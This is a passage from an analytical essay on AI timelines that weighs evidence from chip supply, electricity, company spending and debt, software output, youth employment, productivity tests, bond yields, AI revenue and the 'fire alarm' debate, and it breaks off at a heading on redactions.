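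Anthropic's spending leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending was growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, Anthropic would be spending about $2.5 trillion a year by autumn 2029.

But the world's computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because companies would still add chips every year, and each dollar would buy about 30% more computing power than the year before. The table shows how fast the total would grow if yearly additions had previously been growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips wore out.

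| What happens to spending | Growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps rising as before | 150% | 150% | 150% |
| It stays level | 78% | 57% | 47% |
| It falls by half, then stays level | 39% | 36% | 35% |

So even a freeze would leave computing power growing at about 50% a year for a while. In the example above, the annual chance of AGI falls by two thirds at that growth rate.

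### Chips, memory and electricity in late 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, Epoch AI reported on 29 October. That means it grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these could be due to chance or to a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

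Capacity to run AI agents is growing faster. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them. The number of agents could therefore keep growing quickly for a time even if chip sales slowed.

Memory is one of the inputs in shortest supply. It makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Suppliers have already sold almost all their AI memory for 2027 and 2028, according to a Moody's report described in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Android Authority reported in December that the market researcher IDC also expects the shortage to raise the average smartphone price by about 29% in 2026.

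The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, equivalent to a constant demand of roughly 44 gigawatts.

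The IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with the recent growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside forecasters expected each company to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, after growing 2.5-fold or more in a year. At that rate, these two companies alone would use up the IEA's whole projected increase for AI sometime in 2028. Either their growth will slow before 2030 or the IEA's projection is much too low.

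The IEA expects delays in connecting data centres to the grid. It says planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can now support. Moody's reports that a connection can take years in Northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Some American developers are therefore planning their own power stations, which would shorten the wait but could raise the cost.

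### Who is paying

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* divides the total into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, about eight times as much as a year earlier. The total overstates what the companies will spend on AI in the next few years, because some of the leases last 30 years and it includes items such as content licences. But it also leaves out existing debts and leases. Morgan Stanley counted about $3 trillion of commitments by a slightly different group of seven companies, on top of $770 billion already on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

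From January to September 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on equipment and buildings, more than the $542.9 billion in cash they took in from operations, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Their spending had not exceeded their operating cash since 2011. In the latest quarter, spending exceeded operating cash by $31.8 billion, and only Microsoft took in enough from operations to cover its spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

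They can still borrow, and so can the AI companies they supply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue jumped. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' possible losses on $30 billion of it. Most of the lenders with this protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who also get repaid last, wanted 8.5%. Lenders will therefore finance an AI company's growth if a richer supplier shares the risk, but the supplier would then lose money too if the AI company failed.

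One of the main doubts Todd considered in 2025 was whether AI would earn enough to justify training runs costing more than $10 billion. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so a lack of customers no longer looks like an early limit on growth.

Forecasters disagree about how soon spending will level off. The bank UBS expects $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026). If so, growth will fall from 40% in 2027 to 7% in 2028, and the slowdown Todd predicted will begin on schedule. The research firm TrendForce expects faster growth in 2027, with nine cloud companies increasing their spending by 60%, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

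### A good view of the next two years

Outsiders can see this build-up well before it affects AI. The largest data centres take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, and power connections and chip factories take longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to follow 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Companies also have to tell investors about their largest commitments.

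We already have a fair idea of how much computing power companies will have at the end of 2027. If they began cancelling orders today, the public would probably know a year or more before the shortage affected new models, which is more warning than most other signs give.

### Why a boom proves little

Heavy investment doesn't show that AI is on a short timeline, because we'd expect it in several futures. Companies would build data centres if AI were about to take over AI research, but also if it were only going to become a very profitable office tool. Many of the chips also don't go to the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to run other companies' models or to select posts and advertisements for social media.

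Suppose a boom this large had a 90% chance of happening on a short timeline and a 70% chance otherwise. Seeing the boom would raise the probability of a short timeline from 30% to only 36%. Sarma and colleagues consider investment useful evidence because the investors are well informed and are risking their own money. But informed investors can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, even though the internet went on to change the world.

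Investors could also be too cautious, and a fall in spending would be just as hard to interpret. UBS says it would reconsider its forecasts if AI revenue slowed or if larger investments stopped producing better models, both of which would favour a longer timeline. It would also reconsider them if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for chips, which might be a sign that AI was about to improve much faster.

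Shareholders may lose patience with AI spending. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. But when PYMNTS surveyed technology executives at 180 large American companies in the summer, none planned to cut their AI budget. A cut made to please shareholders would reduce the supply of chips later, but it would not be evidence that AI had stopped improving.

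### Can better ideas replace chips?

A shortage of chips would matter much less if AI systems that do research could make progress without more chips. It may be easier to find enough chips to run these systems than to find enough for their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. A company with 1% of that memory could run at least 330,000 copies, but they would all compete for the same chips to run experiments.

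How much this would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. In a simple model, the speed of research is (½*L*^*r* + ½*C*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *L* is the amount of research labour, *C* is the computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). The table shows how much faster research would go with the same chips.

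| Elasticity | 100 times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No faster | No faster |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the simpler of their two models, labour could readily replace computing power, but in the second, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, labour and computing power each needed the other.

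The size of experiments matters so much because the largest models keep growing. If a company gets four times as many chips but its largest model also needs four times as many, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. If small experiments are just as informative, it can run four times as many of those instead. Researchers learn a lot from small models, but some methods that work on them fail on large ones.

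Better judgement can also save chips. Claude Opus 5.5's advantage over the human experts in TasteVal was like having 2.3 times as many chips for that work. More efficient training methods also mean each experiment needs less computing. But these gains would have to continue, and the easy ones come first. Convergence Analysis argues that a loop of AI improving AI would probably level off unless the wider economy kept supplying it with money and other resources.

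The other estimates are just as far apart. Naam thinks the loop is much too weak to sustain itself, while Kokotajlo thinks an explosion from software alone is more likely than not. Events at Anthropic count against the most pessimistic estimates. If Cotra is right that the company's software is improving two to three times as fast as before, research has already reached or passed the table's limit for an elasticity of 0.5. But Anthropic may have moved more chips to experiments, and the limit would be higher if computing power mattered less than labour. The speedup also doesn't show whether the elasticity is closer to 1 or 2, which greatly affects how far the acceleration could go.

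### Readings, and two possible shocks

| Reading | What it favours | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales keep doubling every nine months through 2028, and AI revenue pays for them | A short timeline, but only weakly | A year or more ahead, from orders and building sites |
| AI progress speeds up at a company whose supply of chips is barely growing | A short timeline and an explosion | Late, unless the company publishes its results |
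| Growth in computing power falls to 50% a year and AI progress slows with it | An intermediate or long timeline | A year ahead for chips, later for progress |
| Spending falls because AI needs fewer chips | Possibly a short timeline | Soon, but it may look like a crash at first |

A collapse in funding would probably change a forecast for 2027 very little, because most of the chips are already in place or on order. It would matter more for a forecast of automated research in 2029 or 2030. UBS thinks delays and mergers are more likely than a general collapse, since five large companies account for about 80% of the spending and the heavily indebted smaller cloud firms for only 8%. If some of the smaller firms failed, their chips would still work, and the surviving AI companies might rent them cheaply.

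A war over Taiwan would be more serious, because one company there, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Todd thought a conflict could delay AGI by several years, into the early 2030s. Existing chips elsewhere would keep running, so OpenAI and Anthropic could expand by taking over other users' share. If they had 15% to 20% of the total, they could multiply their computing power by five to seven at most, which is a little over a year's growth at their recent pace. After that, AI could improve only through better use of existing chips until factories elsewhere replaced the lost supply.

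## Would the economy show the change, and when?

Companies now spend enough on AI to affect the whole economy, but economists disagree about the size of the effect. Ovide (2026) reported in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* that some credited AI spending with at least half of American growth in 2025, while others thought it had added very little. Much of the disagreement is about imports. If an American company buys $100 million of chips made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP.

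On either view, this growth comes from building data centres, not from the work AI does in them.

### Why national statistics might barely move

If AI replaced 20,000 researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies, unemployment in the American labour force of about 170 million people would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. The government publishes the rate to only one decimal place. The companies' sales wouldn't show much either. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, about 0.15% of American output. Better models would eventually change other people's work, but only after customers got them and learned to use them.

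People who expect slow change see the statistics as the real test of whether AI is transforming the world. In Narayanan's account of how technology spreads, the economy changes only in the last of four stages, so he expects years of impressive AI alongside ordinary productivity figures. Erdil expects most growth to come from automation across the whole economy, which would have to appear in output and jobs. Kokotajlo thinks the statistics could stay normal until after the most important decisions have been made.

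### More code, but how much more software?

Programmers adopted AI early, so their output is a good place to look for effects. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other events at the company by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

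A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company's output came close to doubling only in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and developers didn't later undo a larger share of the changes. But each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Developers gained most in newer parts of the code and hardly at all in old ones.

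He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and didn't limit its use. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact effect is uncertain.

An accepted code change isn't yet a product that anyone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work through to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

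Four app marketplaces show a similar pattern. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen, and a larger share of these apps have almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains could be.

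Demirer and colleagues think the human work after coding, such as review and release, is the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work. With that value in the simple formula used earlier for research labour and chips, unlimited code would raise total output by only 26%. Their own model has several stages, so the 26% only illustrates how tight the limit could be.

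The limit may be looser in AI research. An AI company that finds a better training method needs chips to test it, but doesn't have to market it or wait for users to discover it. Slow growth in software releases is therefore better evidence about the wider economy than about when AI will take over AI research.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known warning about jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a paper the economists first published in August 2025. They use records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

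Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% when economists first measured it. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

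Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Young people's employment has fallen most where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where people mainly use it as a helper. This supports the idea that AI is responsible, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

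Later research is divided, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged the use of AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after accounting for remote work. Researchers at Yale found little connection between AI exposure and total employment.

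Even a large effect on young workers is hard to see in total employment. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's payroll sample, and 66% of all jobs in the sample were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, a 19% shortfall in their employment in those two groups would come to about 0.9% of all jobs.

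Total employment at the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%. These figures probably overstate growth in the wider economy, because the sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, but they show no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

None of this is strong evidence about timelines. Employers might hire fewer junior programmers and customer service staff even if AI stopped improving today.

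### Has productivity taken off?

Brynjolfsson argued in February that a productivity "liftoff" had begun, after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He thinks companies spend years reorganising around a new technology before they see the gains.

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes that AI caused the rise in US productivity. If employers hire slowly while output keeps growing, output per worker rises whether or not anyone uses AI. If AI were the cause, the industries that use it most should have gained most, but none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries' productivity sped up through 2024. Figures for individual industries had been published only through that year, so the test can't detect any later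 effect of coding agents.

Americans used AI in only 5.7% of their working hours in mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If AI made each of those hours a third more productive, total productivity would rise by 1.9%. That is roughly one ordinary year's growth, and it would have built up over several years.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

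The Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for a transformation. In a 2021 paper he asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which AI and computing would make growth rise rapidly. In his example, labour stays constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* explains that growth accelerates in this example even though the pace of innovation stays constant, because machines can replace labour fairly easily. As machines improve, they take over more of production, and the fixed supply of workers limits growth less.

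Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) applies three of them to data available in July 2026 and explains why it leaves out the others.

| Nordhaus's test | Why it matters | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace labour | Otherwise a shortage of workers limits growth | Left out, because estimates are unreliable |
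| Productivity growth is rising | Each worker should produce more and more | No change from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Owners of machines earn what workers used to | Rising, as it has for decades |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Machines pile up as growth takes off | Left out, because very productive machines could have the opposite effect |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | These are the machines that replace thinking | Rising on all three measures used |
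| Official figures miss much of the productivity growth | A boom could be under way unrecorded | Left out for now, because data are scarce |

The sixth test matters because falling prices could hide a change. If AI does bookkeeping for $20 that used to cost $500, customers will spend less on it, and statisticians will record lower output unless they recognise that the service is the same.

Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that the singularity was not near. Only two of his tests, the rising shares of capital and of information technology, pointed towards one. After years of rapid progress in AI, those are still the only two that do.

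Stanford's lab also tracks interest rates, energy and several other series. Of its 12 indicators, it rates six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. An indicator is rated mild if it is above the 80th percentile of what older data predict, and strong if it is above the 95th. If nothing had changed, two or three of the 12 would probably pass the 80th percentile by chance. Six did, but the lab deliberately counts the continuation of a trend since 2010 as evidence. Both strong ratings are for such trends, which began long before ChatGPT.

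Workers' share of American output fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, Fortune (2026) reported. It was still at a record low in September 2026, according to *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026). But Haver Analytics, a data company, points out that the official figure counts import duties as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. These duties have risen sharply, and without them workers' share had not fallen since ChatGPT's release.

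In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The share is about 46% now and, at his estimated rise of half a percentage point a year, would take around 70 years to reach 80%. That forecast is reasonable only if the rise doesn't accelerate, which is in dispute. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also models runaway growth, but without assuming that machines easily replace labour. In its model, more machines produce more data, which makes the machines better.

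### The interest-rate argument

The price of a long-term bond depends on what investors expect, so it could show the change before economic statistics, which describe the past. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who believed in a short timeline would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone have even less reason to save. In both cases, lenders would demand more interest.

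Suppose consumption normally grows by 2% a year, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody who consumes twice as much. Ignoring impatience, the real interest rate on a ten-year loan would be 2%. The table shows how this rate would change if people thought AI might transform the world before the loan was due.

| Chance of a transformation | If it makes people ten times as rich as today | If it kills everyone |
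|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 9.3% |

A 50% chance of transformation would show clearly in interest rates, but a small chance would be hard to distinguish from their ordinary movements. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. They consider share prices a worse guide because faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would also lower share prices.

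In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. By July 2026, Stanford's lab found ten-year real rates high but within their historical range, and called this mild evidence of a transformation. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because government borrowing and central banks also affect these rates.

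A more direct test found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined American bond yields around 30 dates on which leading companies released major models. Yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, with average declines of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

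Perhaps investors took these releases as a sign of slower growth, or of a lower risk of catastrophe. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another possibility. If AI makes the economy grow, the government will collect more tax and its debt will be safer, so investors will accept less interest. The kind of model may also matter, since Andrews and Farboodi say a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose after the release of models that anyone can download.

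In theory, interest rates could rise or fall, depending on who receives the gains from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households expect the rich to control most of the AI workers, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially. In a different model that Maresca published a year later, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains could go to people who own risky assets, so the households that buy safe bonds would expect to have less in the future. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to shares. If AI might shrink households' part of the economy, AI shares insure against that loss, and people might pay a lot for them without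 being optimistic.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. Having more of the same goods would make saving less attractive, but new goods might not. Someone who expected AI to invent an expensive treatment for ageing might save everything they could to pay for it.

Market prices might also fail to reflect the change because investors don't know about it. The best evidence is inside a few companies, and even people who have seen it disagree. An investor who did expect a transformation would struggle to profit by betting on higher rates, because the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree while money still matters. Calm bond markets are therefore weak evidence for a long timeline. A large rise in real rates that debt and central banks couldn't explain would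 be more informative, because fewer theories predict it.

### What customers pay

Customers' spending on AI is easier to interpret than bond yields, since few businesses keep paying for something useless. It is also one of the anchors in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo watches whether it grows fourfold in a year or only doubles.

PIMCO, an investment firm, calculated that if 4.9 billion people used AI every month and each brought in $20 a month, the industry would earn about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4% of American output. Anthropic alone would reach that figure in about September 2028 if its revenue grew fourfold every year from its level in May 2026, or in early 2031 if it doubled every year. PIMCO adds that if AI's only benefit was to save labour, businesses could justify paying $1.2 trillion only if workers' share of national income fell by about four percentage points. A fall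 that large would be hard to miss in the national accounts, but the change should appear in revenue first.

Revenue could still grow fast on a long timeline, if AI became an excellent office tool but couldn't choose its own research. Slow growth could be misleading too, because a company short of chips might turn customers away to keep the chips for its own AI researchers. Its revenue would then level off just as progress sped up.

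### How much growth should fast AI cause?

Whether ordinary growth counts against fast AI depends on how much growth fast AI would cause. In a 2023 survey of European economists, cited by Chow and colleagues, 64% said AI would raise global growth to 4–6% over the next decade, though many of them commented that the increase would be smaller. The other 36% expected no change. In the most extreme case Jones and colleagues modelled, US growth reaches 15% a year, and the AI Futures Project expects far more.

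American economic growth usually varies by about two percentage points from year to year. If AI raised average growth by one point, it would take about 16 years of data before the rise was twice as large as the noise left in the average. A jump to 15% annual growth would be obvious within months. So the next few years of growth figures won't be much use for detecting a modest boost. They could quickly confirm an explosion in 2029, but only once it had begun.

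Suppose the national statistics for 2026 had a 70% chance of looking ordinary if AI is on a short timeline and a 95% chance if it isn't. Ordinary statistics would then lower a 30% probability of a short timeline to 24%. The drop is small because most scenarios in which AI takes over its own research by 2030 don't include a transformed economy in 2026.

### Which economic signs could come early

The amounts of notice are rough judgements, and refer to the date when AI can do AI research without people.

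| Reading | What it favours | Who can see it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue keeps growing fourfold a year through 2027 | A short timeline | Anyone, from company accounts | One to two years |
| AI revenue only doubles each year although chips are plentiful | An intermediate or long timeline | Anyone, though only companies know how they use their chips | Probably several years |
| Long-term real rates rise by several points without another explanation | A short timeline, if investors are right | Anyone, every day | Possibly years |
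| Software releases and use begin to grow as fast as code | AI is getting past the human bottlenecks | Researchers with data from GitHub and app stores | About a year |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs fall behind as young ones have | Faster change in the economy, and weakly a short timeline | Anyone, from monthly payroll research | Perhaps none |
| Productivity growth stays above 4% for two years, led by industries that use AI most | Fast spread through the economy, against Narayanan and Kapoor | Anyone, with a long delay for industry figures | Probably none |

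Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want monitoring that works more like quantitative finance, with many indicators updated as new evidence arrives. Payroll research is already fast enough to help a government that wants to support young workers, but it could not be used to detect a model that a company was using only for its own research.

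## How much outsiders could see in time

People outside the AI companies might fail to respond to a short timeline because the evidence stayed inside a company, or because they saw it but disagreed about what it meant or didn't want to look foolish. More disclosure would help with the first problem, but not necessarily with the second.

### The argument over a fire alarm

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no event would ever make it socially acceptable to act as if AGI were close. He drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

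Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look to one another for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm themselves. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it gets people out because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving.

When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that AI had progressed, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than they had assumed. Sceptics can explain away any later achievement in the same way. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.

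The experts were wrong in these cases, and Yudkowsky admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The cases show that an expert's confident denial is weak evidence, but they don't show that a breakthrough is near. Yudkowsky also suggests a test of such confidence, which he tried at a conference on a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

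Katja Grace (2021), who also led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, doubts that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks concern usually builds gradually. One person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and each makes it easier for the next to speak. Scientists' worries about the ozone layer grew this way until 1976, when a report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban some of the chemicals responsible.

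Events since then favour Grace on one point. Yudkowsky expected that even shortly before AGI arrived, people would barely dare to say it might be 10 or 15 years away. But by late 2026 Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, had publicly put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, and such statements had become respectable without any single event making them so. Yudkowsky also expected experts to keep disagreeing until AGI arrived, and so far they have.

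Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone who writes an evacuation policy long before any fire doesn't look frightened, and the policy later gives everyone else a reason to leave other than their own fear. A government could similarly decide now what it would do if particular results appeared, although Sarma and colleagues at RAND warn against making such responses automatic.

### Signs that both sides can explain away

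A government could set an alarm in advance only if it knew which results matter. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for identifying them. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, such as the development of machines that can do every task better than people, and map which milestones depend on which others. The best warning signs, or "canaries", are the milestones that many others depend on. For example, methods for training networks with many layers arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

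For automated AI research, learning on the job would be a good candidate for a canary, because long projects, messy tasks and moves into unfamiliar fields all seem to require it. A high score on a coding test would be a poor one if AI could get it without becoming better at anything else. The map also shows where experts disagree and what might change their minds, which a survey of predicted dates doesn't. But it is only as good as the experts' understanding, and a company might succeed by a route that nobody had drawn. Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype, and they want the canaries to start a public debate while people can still influence the technology.

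Even well-chosen signs may not settle the argument in time, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect, as Toner and colleagues found at the CSET workshop. People who expected fast progress, for example, could blame models' trouble with a mouse and keyboard on the connecting software. If each side thinks a result fits its own view about as well as the other's, neither has a reason under Bayes' rule to change its mind.

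One way to resolve this is to test the excuse. If poor software is to blame, better software should raise scores quickly. Suppose both sides agree in advance that scores have an 80% chance of doubling within six months of an upgrade if AI is on a short timeline, and a 20% chance otherwise. Somebody who starts with a 30% probability of a short timeline should then move to 63% if the scores double and to 10% if they don't. Getting both sides to agree on the numbers is difficult.

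The reaction to METR's November report on Anthropic fits this finding only partly. Several forecasters changed their views a lot after the report, so evidence can still change minds. But most of them already expected fast progress, and Erdil, who didn't, said the report was not enough evidence that an intelligence explosion from software alone is likely.

### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The Indian Express reports that one of the models METR learned about at Anthropic had finished training in July and was still unreleased in November.

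A fixed release delay hides more from outsiders as progress speeds up. Suppose a company always waits four months to release each model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, its best private model has a horizon 2.2 times as long as its best public one. If they double every 1.8 months, the private model's horizon is 4.7 times as long. Toner and colleagues add that models anyone can download could also fall further behind the best models, which would undermine policies that assume they stay close.

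In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) studied whether researchers expect companies to keep more to themselves. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations, so the interviews are a better guide to what researchers think, and why, than to how many think it.

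Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Of the 20 who said clearly what companies would do with models that speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep these models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention.

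The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a company wouldn't want to speed up its competitors. The next most common was the shortage of chips. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a company would want to use its chips itself unless customers would pay ten times what the chips cost. But ten participants thought companies would have to release their models to satisfy investors. Companies can also keep one model private and sell a smaller one that has learned from it.

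Field and colleagues also asked which milestones would show that AI was about to speed up dramatically. The most common answers were about coding, such as a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. One company researcher was waiting for a 40-hour time horizon and expected it to arrive in spring 2027, assuming that the horizon doubled every four months. At METR's latest rate, public models should reach that horizon around January. Other participants suggested an AI that could train a small language model almost unaided, research staff working ten times as fast, or a model that could judge research ideas in a field it hadn't trained on.

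A company would see nearly all of these signs first. Two participants named a different kind of sign, companies deciding to keep their best models for their own research. Outsiders would have trouble telling this apart from an ordinary delay, because in both cases they would see only that no new model had come out.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, while one PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This resembles the embarrassment Yudkowsky described, and it makes academics' silence weaker evidence that nothing is happening. But company researchers aren't neutral either, because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the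 companies can raise money more easily if investors believe in it too.

### What the redactions hid

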